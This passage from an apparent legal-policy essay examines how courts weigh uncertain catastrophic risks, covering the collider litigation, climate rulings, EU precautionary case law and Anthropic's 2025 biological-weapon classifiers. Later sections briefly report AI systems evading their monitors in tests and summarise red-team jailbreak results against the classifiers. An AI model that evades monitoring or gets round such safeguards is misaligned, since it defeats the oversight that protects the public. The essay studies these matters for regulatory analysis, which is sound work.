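Johnson proposes that judges examine the people instead of the physics. They can ask how new the theory is, how often the field has abandoned earlier assurances, whether the organization discourages dissent, and who paid the people who wrote the safety report. Five CERN employees wrote the collider's safety assessment, relying on work by another employee and a scientist who was about to become a visitor there. Johnson thinks a drug company that did this would face an enormous scandal. He also cites physicists who called a 1 in 5,000 risk of destroying the Earth "comfortable", although that risk amounts to 1.3 million expected deaths in a population of 6.5 billion.

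A judge who doesn't understand how neural networks work could still ask the same questions about an AI developer's risk report, such as whether its writers own shares in the company and what happened to the last employee who objected to a release. The answers would help the judge decide how far to trust the report, but not how dangerous the model is. Nearly everyone who understands a new technology works on it, so a court that stopped projects whenever the experts had a stake in them would stop most projects. Bias therefore seems a better reason to order an independent review than to stop a project.

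American courts sometimes stop an activity merely because it is dangerous. Johnson's best example is *Harris Stanley Coal & Land Co. v. Chesapeake & Ohio Railway* (1946). A mining company planned to remove the coal pillars supporting a mountainside above a railway. The trial judge refused to intervene because he thought a landslide would hit a passing train only by coincidence. The appeals court reversed him, saying that a court of equity "will not gamble with human life, at whatever odds". Taken literally, that rule would forbid almost every activity. But the court knew where the mountain was, who was mining under it and which trains passed below, and none of that depended on new physics.

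### When the safety argument may be wrong

Johnson's questions about people have a mathematical counterpart. When a safety report puts the chance of a disaster at one in a billion, that figure holds only if the report's argument is sound. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, give a formula that also covers the case in which it isn't:

> Chance of disaster = (chance if the argument is sound × chance that it is sound) + (chance if the argument is flawed × chance that it is flawed)

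Suppose there is a 1 in 1,000 chance that the argument is flawed, and a 1 in 1,000 chance of disaster if it is. The first part of the sum is just under one in a billion. The second is 1/1,000 × 1/1,000, or one in a million. The total is about a thousand times the reported figure, and nearly all of it comes from the chance that the argument is flawed.

This example probably understates the chance of a flaw. Ord and colleagues cite an estimate that journals would retract between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 100 papers if they all received as much scrutiny as the leading ones, and many flawed papers are never retracted. One safety argument for the Long Island accelerator took about 30 steps. If each had a 1 in 10,000 chance of error, the chance of at least one error would be about 0.3%.

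The other number, the chance of disaster if the argument is flawed, is much harder to estimate, and the result depends on it. With a 1 in 1,000 chance of a flaw, the possible flaw adds more than the reported risk only if this number is above one in a million. If it is one in 10 million, the possible flaw adds a tenth of the reported risk. A flawed argument can also have a true conclusion. The Long Island machine had been running for five years when two researchers noticed that its safety case relied too heavily on the Earth's survival so far, since nobody would be around to observe the Earth's destruction. They corrected the argument and still put the risk below one in a trillion per year.

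Ord and colleagues asked what would make the risk from the Large Hadron Collider acceptable. If society would tolerate 1,000 expected deaths, the chance of destroying the Earth must be below about 1 in 6.5 million. Even if only one safety argument in 10,000 is flawed, the chance of disaster given a flaw must then be below 0.15%. They thought nobody had justified so low a figure, and wanted more analysis before the collider started. *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017) reports that a CERN physicist had spoken of probabilities below 10⁻⁴⁰. Such a small number is almost no guide to the real risk, because the calculation is far more likely than that to contain an error.

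One objection is that this reasoning would forbid everything, since nobody can be certain that dropping a pencil won't destroy the world. Ord and colleagues reply that without a plausible mechanism, *not* dropping it is just as likely to do so, and the two possibilities cancel out. This reply resembles the German court's demand for a coherent account. The two approaches differ when a mechanism exists but mainstream science rejects it. The court treats the remaining doubt as part of the residual risk that everyone must bear, while under the formula, most of the danger may come from that doubt. Both can be right, because the court was deciding what a citizen may demand, and Ord and colleagues were estimating how large the danger is.

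The practical remedy is usually to get a second argument rather than halt the activity. If two independent arguments each have a 1 in 1,000 chance of being flawed, the chance that both are is one in a million. The chance is higher if the teams making the arguments share assumptions, as two teams at the same company often do. Ord and colleagues therefore recommend having one group assess the risk while another tries to show that the danger is real.

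For AI, the formula matters most when a developer reports a very low risk. If the reported risk is already 1 in 100, a 1 in 1,000 chance of a flaw can add at most a tenth of a percentage point. But safety arguments about AI are probably less reliable than arguments in physics. Suppose, with invented figures, that a safety case puts the risk at 1 in 100,000, but one in ten such cases is flawed, and the risk when a case is flawed is 1 in 100. The overall risk is then about 1 in 1,000, a hundred times the reported figure. A court or regulator that accepted the reported figure without asking how reliable it was would greatly underestimate the risk.

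### The duty to protect in Europe

Europeans who want more protection can often rely on human rights, with mixed success. In *Athanassoglou v. Switzerland* (2000), people living near the Beznau II nuclear plant objected when the Swiss government renewed its operating license. No Swiss court could review the decision, so the residents argued before the European Court of Human Rights that they had been denied a hearing. They lost by twelve votes to five. The majority held that they had not shown a danger to themselves that was "not only serious but also specific and, above all, imminent". It thought they were objecting to nuclear power as such, and that each country should decide whether to use nuclear power through its own democratic process.

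The requirement was partly circular, because the residents needed evidence of a specific and imminent danger to get the hearing at which they could have tested the evidence. Someone worried about an AI catastrophe would have the same problem, made harder because the companies hold much of the evidence.

In *Neubauer* (2021), young people and others challenged Germany's climate law, which required a 55% cut in emissions by 2030 but included few rules for the years after that. The German Constitutional Court did not find that the state had breached its duty to protect them, since its measures weren't plainly inadequate. But it held the law partly unconstitutional because it would lead to too much restriction of freedom in the future. The law would let Germany use up by 2030 nearly all the carbon dioxide that expert advisers estimated it could still emit, and later governments would then have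 to restrict almost every kind of freedom very quickly.

The argument in *Neubauer* that lax rules today can lead to heavy interference with rights later may fit AI better than the duty to protect does. If developers release the full weights of a dangerous model, nobody can recall them, and a later government might have to monitor everyone who owns powerful computers. But the judges in *Neubauer* had a figure for how much carbon dioxide Germany could still emit, and no one has a comparable figure for how much AI capability a society can release before it has to restrict everybody.

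The European Court of Human Rights went further in *KlimaSeniorinnen* (2024), a case brought by an association of older Swiss women and four of its members. By sixteen votes to one, it held that Switzerland had violated the right to private and family life by failing to set a proper limit on its remaining emissions and by missing its earlier targets. Like the Dutch judges in *Urgenda*, it did not accept a country's small share of emissions as an excuse. It gave states little discretion over whether to protect people from climate change, but much more over how to do so. The four women's own claims failed because they hadn't shown that climate change affected them severely enough. However, the court allowed the association to sue on its members' behalf and found that Swiss courts had wrongly refused to hear its case.

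The residents of Beznau had lost before the same court 24 years earlier. The court regards climate change as a special case, and the evidence was also very different. In the climate case, heat waves were already killing older people, and governments had accepted the underlying science in international agreements. Governments have reached no similar agreement on how likely an AI catastrophe is or which limits would prevent one.

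### The suit against AI developers

On November 12, 2026, Public Citizen and three other nonprofits asked a California state court to bar Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX's AI business from developing or deploying new models (Swenson, 2026, *Advocacy groups sue AI giants to freeze new models*, Associated Press). In their complaint, the groups cite cyberattacks by AI systems and the companies' own warnings that the technology could destroy humanity.

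The plaintiffs are suing under California's Unfair Competition Law and list five practices they call unlawful. These include having AI systems improve themselves recursively and developing artificial general intelligence or superintelligence, according to Bot Mutiny's *Nonprofits Sue OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta to Freeze Frontier AI* (2026). As of November 13, no defendant had responded and no judge had ruled.

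The plaintiffs may have an easier time establishing standing than Wagner and Sancho did, because state courts don't have to follow the federal rule on speculative fears. The Unfair Competition Law requires a private plaintiff to have lost money or property, but in 2023 the California Supreme Court held that an association can meet this requirement by diverting staff time to fight a practice that threatens its mission.

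Finding a broken rule is harder. The law covers "unlawful, unfair or fraudulent" business practices, and "unlawful" means violating some other law, but no American statute forbids building superintelligence. Johnson noted that an injunction against the collider would have been easy to get if the machine had violated a binding safety standard. The Hawaii case failed partly because the plaintiffs had no such standard to rely on and had to stretch an environmental law instead. If the nonprofits rely on "unfair", the judge has to decide how much risk is too much.

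Judges have avoided that question in almost all of these cases. In the American cases, they could order an agency to finish its analysis, but no federal agency licenses the training of AI models, so a court would have no official study to send back. The lack of a licensing agency helps the plaintiffs a little, because courts don't give a company the full deference they give an agency. The defendants will probably answer that lawmakers have already chosen how to regulate these models, since California's SB 53 requires large developers to publish safety frameworks and does not ban their models. They can add that California courts may refuse to use the Unfair Competition Law to settle complex questions of economic policy.

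The executives' warnings are the plaintiffs' best evidence because people seldom exaggerate the dangers of what they sell, although a skeptic might say that in this industry a warning also advertises how powerful the product is. But most of the warnings concern AI in general over many years. They don't show that a particular model threatens particular people, whereas the railway could show such a specific threat from its mountain. The recent break-ins come closer to showing this because they happened and the companies had failed to prevent them, but they are far less serious than human extinction.

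The breadth of the request may be the largest obstacle. In *Heckler*, the appeals court kept one experiment on hold and let the agency consider others. A judge who took the nonprofits' evidence seriously could also order something narrower than a freeze on five companies, such as forbidding one company to let its models run a particular kind of research until outsiders have examined its safety case. That order would burden far fewer people, and the nonprofits would have to prove much less to get it.

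## The precautionary principle and how courts have joined it to proportionality

People who want governments to act before a harm is proven usually appeal to the precautionary principle, under which scientific uncertainty about a serious harm does not by itself justify inaction. European courts apply both this principle and proportionality to the same measures, though critics often treat the two as opposites because precaution seems to favor restrictions whenever someone can describe a disaster. How well the two principles fit together depends on which version of the precautionary principle a court uses.

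### Three versions

The best-known version of the precautionary principle comes from the Rio Declaration, which governments adopted at a United Nations conference in 1992. Under it, where there are threats of serious or irreversible damage, states may not use "lack of full scientific certainty" as a reason to postpone cost-effective measures against environmental harm. A government can still decline to act for other reasons, such as that a measure would cost too much or wouldn't work.

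The case for the Rio version is that proof may come too late. In 1991, when the evidence that people were warming the climate was weaker than it is now, Vanuatu's ambassador told other negotiators, "The proof, we fear, will kill us." *Confronting Catastrophic Risk* (Druzin, Boute and Ramsden, 2025) compares this warning with those of AI experts.

Under a second, permissive version of the principle, uncertainty allows a state to act but doesn't oblige it to. World Trade Organization judges took roughly this view in 2001, when Canada challenged France's ban on asbestos. They held that a government may rely in good faith on a minority scientific opinion if it comes from qualified and respected sources. The democratic argument for this version is that scientists can estimate a risk, but the people exposed to it should decide how much of it to accept. A rule that required scientific consensus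 would let the most skeptical experts make that decision for them. But a citizen who thinks the state is doing too little can't use the permissive version to make it act.

The strictest version shifts the burden of proof. Under the UN's World Charter for Nature (1982), activities "should not proceed" where people do not fully understand their potential adverse effects. The best argument for this version is that the party creating a danger may hold most of the evidence about it, as Judge Weeramantry of the International Court of Justice pointed out in a 1995 dissent, when New Zealand tried to reopen a case about French nuclear tests. That is usually true of AI developers. Many countries already make companies show that medicines and pesticides are safe before selling them. But nobody fully understands the effects of anything new, so taken literally the Charter would stop nearly all innovation.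 In a 2010 ruling on a dispute between Argentina and Uruguay about pulp mills, the International Court of Justice declined to treat a precautionary approach as reversing the burden of proof.

Suppose a new model might help someone make a dangerous pathogen, and tests are inconclusive. Under the Rio version, the government can't use the inconclusive tests as a reason to delay a cheap safeguard. Under the permissive version, the government may limit the model to vetted users but doesn't have to. Under the burden-shifting version, the developer can't release the model until it shows that the model is safe.

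### Sunstein's objection

Cass Sunstein, the American legal scholar who described probability neglect, made the most influential objection to the precautionary principle in *Laws of Fear* (2005). He objected to the strong version, which forbids any step that might cause serious harm, but had little quarrel with weaker ones. Regulation might also cause serious harm. If officials delay a drug because it may have side effects, patients may die waiting for it. If they ban a pesticide, malaria may spread. Applied consistently, the strong principle therefore prohibits regulating, not regulating and everything in between. Sunstein thought people fail to notice this because they look at only some of the risks, usually the most vivid ones.

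AI safeguards have the same problem, since limiting an AI's help with biology to vetted laboratories could delay a cure. The law professor John McGinnis argues that the benefits of AI are certain while experts disagree about whether it threatens human existence, so regulators should wait until they know more. Druzin and colleagues answer that critics who cite Sunstein against AI regulation leave out his "Anti-Catastrophe Principle", which covers potentially catastrophic risks to which nobody can assign probabilities. For these risks, Sunstein favored a large margin of safety and didn't ask regulators to show that the benefits exceed the costs, though he wanted them to choose the cheapest effective means.

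This narrower principle helps with AI only if there are no usable probabilities for the danger. Experts have estimated the probability of an AI catastrophe, but their estimates differ so widely that a regulator can reasonably distrust them all. The principle also doesn't settle what to do when the precaution could itself lead to a catastrophe.

### Maximin and its conditions

The Anti-Catastrophe Principle is based on maximin, a rule from decision theory that says to choose the option whose worst outcome is least bad. Suppose the worst that could happen if a developer releases a model is a billion deaths, and the worst that could happen if it waits a year is 50,000 deaths from diseases the model would have helped to treat. Under maximin, the developer should wait, even if the chance of the billion deaths were one in a trillion (0.001 expected deaths) and the 50,000 deaths were almost certain.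 This is absurd as a general rule. The economist John Harsanyi pointed out in 1975 that someone who followed it would turn down a much better job in another city because the plane there might crash.

Maximin has more plausible uses under certain conditions. John Rawls, the political philosopher, had set out three of them in *A Theory of Justice* (1971), and Stephen Gardiner (2006), in *A Core Precautionary Principle*, borrowed these and added the fourth:

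- The people deciding have no reliable probabilities.
- They care relatively little about gains beyond what the cautious option guarantees.
- The other options have outcomes they could hardly accept.
- The outcomes they consider are realistic.

Harsanyi's traveler knows that plane crashes are very rare and cares a great deal about the better job, so maximin doesn't apply to that choice.

Of Gardiner's conditions, the one about gains best distinguishes AI safeguards from one another. Society loses little from a few extra weeks of testing, so people may well care more about avoiding a catastrophe than about having the model slightly sooner. If AI development stopped for decades, society could lose many cures and a great deal of wealth, and a sick person would not regard those gains as unimportant. Gardiner's conditions therefore support a permanent ban much less clearly than precautions that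 sacrifice little.

Sunstein accepted the argument but worried that it was close to trivial, since people should obviously remove a danger of catastrophe if they give up almost nothing by doing so. In practice, the conditions allow somewhat larger sacrifices. OpenAI's new monitoring adds roughly 20% to its computing bill, a real cost but one that a person could accept without losing anything they greatly need.

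The realism condition is harder to apply. If a regulator counts the possibility that withholding a model lets a natural pandemic kill a billion people because scientists lacked it, the worst outcome of withholding is as bad as the worst outcome of releasing, and the regulator can't use maximin to choose between them. Someone therefore has to decide whether the pandemic scenario is realistic enough to count.

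Daniel Steel offered a more direct answer to Sunstein in *Philosophy and the Precautionary Principle* (2015). He argues that a usable version of the principle has to specify how strong the evidence and how bad the harm must be, and what precaution follows. He also requires consistency, which rules out a precaution if the version of the principle that justifies it also gives grounds to reject it. Among the precautions that remain, he prefers the less costly ones.

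A rule might require people to restrict any activity that could kill millions through a scientifically plausible mechanism. It would restrict the release of an unguarded model that can help design pathogens. It might also rule out a permanent halt to all use of AI in biology, since the next natural pandemic could kill millions whom an AI-designed vaccine would have saved. Limiting the model to vetted laboratories would probably not kill millions by any plausible mechanism, so the rule would permit it. The strong principle no longer paralyzes the regulator, because it doesn't rule out every option.

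The answer depends on the severity of harm the rule specifies. If the rule covered anything that might kill 100 people, a vetting requirement that caused 500 deaths by delaying medical research would fail as well. Steel's method usefully requires regulators to state this threshold, but choosing it is a value judgment. He calls the combination of consistency and efficiency "proportionality," and his preference for the cheaper precaution is close to a court's necessity step.

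### The Commission's guidelines

EU law joined the two principles well before Steel did. The EU treaties mention precaution but don't define it. After years of disputes over food safety and trade, the European Commission's *Communication from the Commission on the precautionary principle* (2000) set out how the Commission meant to use the principle, partly to stop governments from using it to disguise protectionism.

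The Communication separates two decisions, the first of which is whether to act at all. Officials must identify a possible harm and get as complete a scientific evaluation as possible. They may invoke the precautionary principle only if the data leave the risk too uncertain to determine. They should also consider the views of a minority of scientists if that minority is credible and reputable. Even then they may decide to do nothing, because how much risk society should accept is an "eminently political" question. They may also choose a mild measure, such as funding research or warning the public.

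The European Commission requires any precautionary measure to be proportionate to the chosen level of protection, non-discriminatory and consistent with similar measures. Officials must examine the benefits and costs of acting and of not acting, and review the measure as the science develops. They should consider less restrictive alternatives that protect equally well, and they must not aim for zero risk. A total ban may be excessive for some dangers, though it may be the only possible response to others.

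The consistency requirement could help an AI regulator who has little direct evidence. Under the Communication, a measure against a poorly understood danger should be comparable in nature and scope to measures in equivalent areas where scientists have all the data. For a model that gives expert help with pathogens, the regulator could look at the legal requirements for people who handle the pathogens themselves. If laboratories need a license and a named person in charge, similar conditions for access to the model would be easier to defend than unrestricted access or a ban.

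The Commission also warned against considering only immediate risks. When harm appears ten or twenty years after exposure, people can reduce it only at the time of exposure. The nearest equivalent in AI is publishing a model's weights. The argument from *Neubauer*, that doing too little now leads to harsher restrictions later, also applies to that decision.

### Antibiotics in animal feed

In December 1998 the EU banned four antibiotics that farmers added to feed to make animals grow faster. Scientists suspected that bacteria in the animals would become resistant and pass the resistance to bacteria in people, so that related human medicines would stop working. Pfizer made one of the four, virginiamycin, and sued. The EU's own expert committee had concluded that virginiamycin posed no immediate risk to public health.

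The Court of First Instance (2002) upheld the ban and set out when institutions may rely on precaution. *Precautionary Principle*, a commentary in the *German Law Journal*, explains that institutions do not need conclusive evidence that the risk is real or of how serious its effects would be, but they cannot act on a "purely hypothetical" risk or scientifically unverified conjecture. They first need a risk assessment that considers the probability and severity of the harm. They may depart from their own experts' advice, as they did here, if they give reasons of comparable scientific quality.

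An AI regulator would find this standard easier to meet than the demand for specific facts in the German dragnet case. In *Pfizer*, evidence that resistance could pass from animals to people was enough, though nobody had proved that virginiamycin had made any patient's infection untreatable. By analogy, a trial in which a model helped untrained people complete laboratory tasks might justify a restriction without evidence of a particular group planning an attack. The difference in standards is defensible because the dragnet burdened millions of people personally, while the feed ban mainly burdened companies selling a product.

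Purely theoretical arguments about AI would be less likely to meet the court's standard. The best-known thought experiment in the field is about a machine that turns everything, including people, into paper clips because its only goal is to make more of them. It explains how an AI system could be dangerous without hating anyone, but it isn't scientific evidence that a particular model behaves that way. Tests in which a current model evades its monitors are much closer to what the court required.

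### Two judgments about bees

On May 17, 2018, the EU's General Court, formerly the Court of First Instance, decided two sets of cases about insecticides and bees, which it summarized in a press release, *The General Court confirms the validity of the restrictions* (2018). In 2013 the Commission had restricted three insecticides from the neonicotinoid family, which Bayer and Syngenta sold, and a fourth, fipronil, which BASF sold. Syngenta sought at least €367.9 million in compensation.

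Bayer and Syngenta lost entirely. New studies had found that doses too small to kill bees still reduced the share of foraging bees that returned to the hive and affected the development of bumblebee colonies. EU law had also become stricter about harm to bees since the original approvals. The court held that the Commission didn't have to wait until the danger became fully apparent, and that protecting health and the environment takes precedence over economic interests.

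The court's division of the burden of proof may be useful for AI. A company that applies for approval of a pesticide has to show that it meets the safety conditions. To restrict the pesticide before the approval expires, the Commission has to show that it no longer meets them. The Commission needs solid and convincing evidence that raises reasonable doubts about safety, but it doesn't have to resolve the scientific uncertainty. A regulator that licensed AI models could work the same way. The developer would have to make the case for releasing a new model, and the regulator would need new evidence, such as a serious incident or a better test, to restrict one already in use.

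The Commission had also banned the sale and use of seeds already treated with the three neonicotinoids. The court accepted that no milder measure would have worked, because existing stocks could otherwise have been moved between countries and planted. A regulator that withdrew an AI model would face the same difficulty if copies remained in circulation.

BASF, a manufacturer, persuaded the General Court to annul most of the Commission's restrictions on fipronil. The court annulled them because the Commission had not first compared the consequences of acting with those of doing nothing, an omission that it held breached the precautionary principle itself.

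Bayer and Syngenta had made a similar complaint about their own products without success. The court found that the Commission had examined the likely effects of acting and not acting, including economic effects, and had taken them into account. Officials don't need precise figures where these are impossible to get or would take disproportionate effort. Bayer appealed to the European Court of Justice and lost (*Case C‑499/18 P*, 2021).

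The fipronil judgment removes part of Sunstein's objection, at least in the EU, because officials who invoke precaution have to consider what people lose through a restriction as well as what they gain. But the court required only that officials make this comparison. It didn't decide whether the gains outweighed the losses, so the Commission could in principle have adopted the same rule again after a proper assessment.

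An international tribunal reached a similar result in April 2025. The UK and Scottish governments had taken almost the same precaution, closing English and Scottish waters in the North Sea to fishing for sandeels, small fish that seabirds eat. The EU objected. The UK Government's *Response to arbitration tribunal final report* notes that the tribunal upheld the Scottish closure but found a procedural error in the decision on English waters, and that Britain doesn't have to reverse either closure. LexisNexis' *EU–UK TCA arbitration upholds North Sea sandeel ban* (2025) describes the error as a procedural breach of proportionality.

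### When precaution counts against an approval

The same case law can help people who want more protection. Leonelli, in *Judicial Review of Compliance with the Precautionary Principle from Paraquat to Blaise*, treats precaution as an inner limit on the broad discretion of EU institutions. In 2007, Sweden persuaded the Court of First Instance to annul the Commission's approval of paraquat, a highly poisonous weedkiller. The approval had included restrictions on its use. The court held that where a product is acceptable only with restrictions, officials must establish beyond reasonable doubt that the restrictions make it safe enough.

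This reasoning would set a demanding standard for tiered safeguards. A developer typically argues that a model is dangerous without its filters and acceptable with them, so by analogy with paraquat, evidence about the filters matters most. If a regulator approved such a model without testing whether skilled people could get past the filters, someone could challenge the approval as too lax. The analogy would be strongest for a future law that required approval before release, because the court in the paraquat case was interpreting a particular law on pesticides.

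### A phone mast in Sydney

The clearest judicial account of when the precautionary principle applies comes from an Australian case, *Telstra v Hornsby Shire Council* (2006). Telstra, a telephone company, wanted to put mobile phone antennas on the roof of a club in suburban Sydney. Residents feared the radiation, and the council refused permission. Justice Brian Preston, the chief judge of the Land and Environment Court of New South Wales, held that the principle applies only if there is both a threat of serious or irreversible environmental damage and considerable scientific uncertainty about it. If scientists are fairly sure of the damage, ordinary prevention is enough.

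Once both are met, the burden of proof shifts, and the decision-maker must assume that the threat is real unless the developer shows that it doesn't exist or is negligible. A developer who fails to show this can still get approval, because the decision-maker then weighs the assumed damage against everything else, including the project's benefits. Any precaution must also be proportionate. In this case the burden never shifted, because the antennas would expose people to radiation far below the national safety limit and so posed no threat of serious damage. The residents' fear was sincere but wasn't evidence of such a threat, and Telstra got its permission.

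Preston also held that a more significant and more uncertain threat calls for more precaution. Alexy's weight formula instead gives a danger less weight when the evidence for it is poor. The two can therefore give opposite answers on the same facts. In the earlier vetting example, the speculative pandemic scored 1 against a burden of 2, so the safeguard failed. If a judge found that Preston's conditions were met and treated the threat as real, the pandemic would score 4 and the safeguard would pass.

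Preston's approach works best when the assumed damage is limited. A planning authority can assume that a project will destroy a wetland and still decide that a new hospital matters more. But if an authority assumes that an AI model will kill a billion people, no benefit could outweigh that. For a remote catastrophe, the outcome therefore depends almost entirely on how much evidence a court requires before it treats the threat as serious.

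### Where the two approaches part

The table compares the proportionality test in cases about rights with the precautionary principle.

| | Proportionality test | Precautionary principle |
|---|---|---|
| Trigger | A measure limits someone's right | A plausible threat of serious harm, plus scientific uncertainty |
| Burden of proof | The government justifies the restriction | In the EU, officials need evidence that raises reasonable doubts about safety; where the law requires prior approval, or once *Telstra*'s conditions are met, the company has to answer the doubts |
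| Forgone benefits | Part of the burden, with full weight | In the EU, officials must examine them, but health comes before economic interests; strict versions ignore them |
| Duration | No fixed end, though a shorter measure is milder | As long as the science is incomplete and the risk is too high for society to accept, with research and regular review |

Of the four differences, AI developers and regulators could most easily learn from duration. World Trade Organization rules on food safety require a country that acts on insufficient evidence to seek better evidence and review its measure within a reasonable time. The European Commission adds that officials shouldn't use tight budgets or political priorities to excuse long delays. Under a similar rule, a precautionary limit on an AI model would come with a duty to run the tests that could end it. Without that duty, the limit could last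 indefinitely because nobody would have to resolve the uncertainty that justified it.

EUR-Lex's official summary, *The precautionary principle*, confirms that authorities may make a producer prove the absence of danger, but only case by case and never as a general rule for all products. For the most capable AI models, making the developer prove this and pay for the tests seems easy to justify, because the developer has the model, the staff and the computing power. It would be much harder to justify for a small company that adapts someone else's model to sort invoices.

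### Both principles in one AI code

The EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI models adopts both the precautionary principle and proportionality. Its *Safety and Security Chapter* (2025) opens with lettered recitals that guide interpretation of the commitments that follow. The full text is in the Future of Life Institute's online copy, *Safety & Security Chapter*.

Under recital (c), on proportionality, the degree of scrutiny, especially the level of detail in documents and reports, should be proportionate to the systemic risks, and developers need not repeat assessments that are still appropriate. This compares effort with risk, as Anthropic's older policy did, and leaves out the burden on users. Recital (g) gives the precautionary principle an important role where the data don't yet allow a complete assessment, and has developers consider trends in adoption and research when they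 identify risks. For example, if a developer's last three models solved 10%, 25% and 45% of a set of hacking tasks, it should plan for a model that solves most of them.

The two recitals apply to different stages. Precaution adds to the dangers a developer must consider, and proportionality limits how much work the developer must do on each. This leaves a gap when one of those dangers is poorly understood. The developer may estimate that the risk is low, assess it only lightly as a result, and never find out that the estimate was wrong. The step-by-step testing that Mougan and colleagues propose is one way to close this gap.

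Recital (a) probably does more for precaution than the recital named after the precautionary principle. It will often require developers to use at least state-of-the-art methods, unless a less advanced method can "conclusively" rule out the systemic risk. The burden of proof is therefore on developers who want to do less. Recital (f) covers some of what a court would ask at the necessity step. It encourages targeted methods, such as safeguards against biological weapons that don't unduly reduce a model's usefulness for medicine, and recognizes cheaper alternatives that achieve equal or better safety.

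The commitments put the forward-looking part of recital (g) into practice. For each systemic risk with defined tiers, a developer must estimate when it will have a model beyond the highest tier its models have reached so far. It may give a range of dates or a probability distribution, with the assumptions behind it. A regulator can compare these forecasts with what happened and ask a developer why they are repeatedly wrong, whereas outsiders on their own can't do much with a promise to be cautious.

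The European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* lists Anthropic, Google and OpenAI among the companies that signed the Code, and xAI as having signed only the safety chapter. Meta is not on the list. Companies that don't sign must show that they comply with the AI Act in some other way.

### A duty to regulate AI?

Druzin and colleagues make a much larger claim, that international law already obliges states to regulate AI because it might cause human extinction. They argue that the precautionary principle has grown from an environmental rule into a general principle of international law, and that the right to life requires states to prevent deaths as well as refrain from causing them, even if private companies create the danger. They also argue that the threat from AI is grave enough to trigger this duty, even though experts disagree about how likely the threat is or whether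 it exists at all.

The first part is contested. International tribunals increasingly link precaution to the care states must take to prevent harm, and an advisory opinion on the seabed applied that duty where there are "plausible indications of potential risks". But a World Trade Organization panel found in 2006 that no international court had authoritatively recognized precaution as a general principle, and some scholars think it applies only to the environment. Druzin and colleagues acknowledge these views in their notes.

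The right to life is a firmer basis. The UN Human Rights Committee, which monitors the main treaty on civil and political rights, requires states to address "reasonably foreseeable" threats to life, and a state can breach this duty even if nobody dies. The European Court of Human Rights has applied similar duties to dangerous activities. *Öneryıldız v. Turkey* (2004) concerned a methane explosion at a rubbish tip in Istanbul that buried nearby homes and killed 39 people. The court held that states must regulate the licensing, operation and supervision of such sites, and its reasoning is not limited to dangers from rubbish.

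The precedents still don't cover an uncertain extinction risk. At the tip, experts had warned the authorities about the methane two years before it exploded. Druzin and colleagues also cite *Billy v. Australia* (2022), in which the Human Rights Committee considered threats to life from rising seas 10 to 15 years ahead. But the Committee found no violation of the right to life, partly because that left Australia time to protect the islanders. (It did find violations of their rights to home, family life and culture.) The Committee expressly endorsed a precautionary approach to the right to life when writing about the environment and climate change. A lawyer would have to argue by analogy from those dangers, which governments jointly recognize, to an extinction risk that they don't.

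The evidence about AI has improved since the article appeared. Druzin and colleagues relied mainly on surveys, expert warnings and thought experiments. In one 2022 survey, over a third of the AI researchers who responded thought AI could plausibly cause a catastrophe this century as bad as all-out nuclear war. Since then, AI systems have broken into real computer networks and evaded their monitors in tests. These incidents make it harder for a government to dismiss loss of control as conjecture, though they don't establish a risk of extinction.

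If the duty exists, it is fairly modest. States would have to assess the danger and set up an effective framework of laws and supervision, with wide discretion over how. The EU could point to its AI Act and to the Code, which includes loss of control among the risks signatories must assess. A state that hosts leading developers and relies on voluntary commitments would have a weaker defence, especially because the duty can cover harm that its companies cause abroad.

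In one passage, Druzin and colleagues go further and want governments to keep AI products off the market until people fully understand their potential adverse effects. This applies the World Charter for Nature's rule to AI, and it conflicts with EU case law, which doesn't require anyone to prove the absence of all risk because such proof is generally impossible. It would also leave out forgone benefits, and the fipronil restrictions failed in court because of the same omission. Authorities can require a developer to produce evidence of safety before release without requiring complete understanding, and that duty would be much easier to defend in court.

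## Two AI measures taken through the four steps

Two AI measures have enough of a public record for an outsider to apply all four steps of the proportionality test. In May 2025 Anthropic switched on safeguards against biological weapons before it knew whether its new model needed them. In June 2026 the US Commerce Department issued an export-control order that led Anthropic to withdraw two models from all customers worldwide. Applying the test here is an exercise, because US law did not require either measure to pass it.

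### The safeguards Anthropic switched on early

Claude Opus 4 did clearly better than its predecessor on some weapons-related tests, and some outside testers found it different in kind from any model they had tried. Anthropic hadn't established that the model crossed the threshold for significantly helping non-experts make weapons of mass destruction. But under Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025), the company had to treat a model as over the threshold unless it could show that the model was sufficiently far below it, which it couldn't yet do for Opus 4. Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) describes the resulting safeguards as "a precautionary measure" that the company might turn off if the model proved not to need them.

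The main safeguard was a set of classifiers, separate AI models that read each conversation as it happens and block a narrow range of dangerous information. Anthropic added slower checks afterward, rewards of up to $26,000 for people who reported a way past the classifiers, and tighter security against theft of the model.

At the first step, a judge would ask what the safeguards were meant to achieve. Anthropic's policy required them to withstand "persistent attempts to misuse" the model. The company's *AI Safety Level 3 Deployment Safeguards Report* (2025) explained that nobody could ground an estimate of the risk in real-world statistics. Anthropic therefore aimed to put significant obstacles in the way of the most likely routes to a weapon. It rejected stricter readings of the policy partly because they could bring "disproportionate costs relative to their benefits".

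A company that aims at "significant obstacles" can decide for itself when it has built enough of them. An invented number would not have made the aim more honest, but the safeguards report does contain one figure that could serve as a target. Anthropic expected highly effective, publicly known universal jailbreaks to be available on no more than one day in every five to ten. It also assumed that an attacker would need the model's help for weeks or months. Someone with a 90-day project might therefore have a working jailbreak for 9 to 18 days, although most jailbreaks also make the model's answers worse. The safeguards pass the first step because their aim is plainly legitimate, but Anthropic didn't explain why that much exposure was acceptable.

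### What the classifiers stopped

The suitability step only requires that the classifiers make an attack somewhat harder, and there is good evidence that they do. Anthropic invited the public to attack an earlier version, which guarded against questions about chemical weapons. Of the 339 people who got past it on the first of eight questions, four got past it on all eight, which took them an estimated 50 hours on average. In automated tests, the version Anthropic planned to release blocked 99.7% of about 10,000 disguised versions of harmful biology questions.

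The company pointed out that the classifiers it deployed might be easier to beat than the ones the public had attacked, because they were smaller and tuned to refuse less. At first, the deployed classifiers covered only biological weapons, although the threshold also covered chemical, radiological and nuclear weapons.

Later results suggest that the method improved. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) reports that testers found 13 serious weaknesses in 695,000 attempts against the older design and two in 226,000 against a new one. The new rate is about half the old one, but the numbers are small. At the old rate, testers would have expected about four weaknesses in the second trial, and would have found two or fewer by chance about one time in five. In more than 1,700 hours of testing, no attack on the final system got answers to all eight questions in the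 detail an unguarded model would give.

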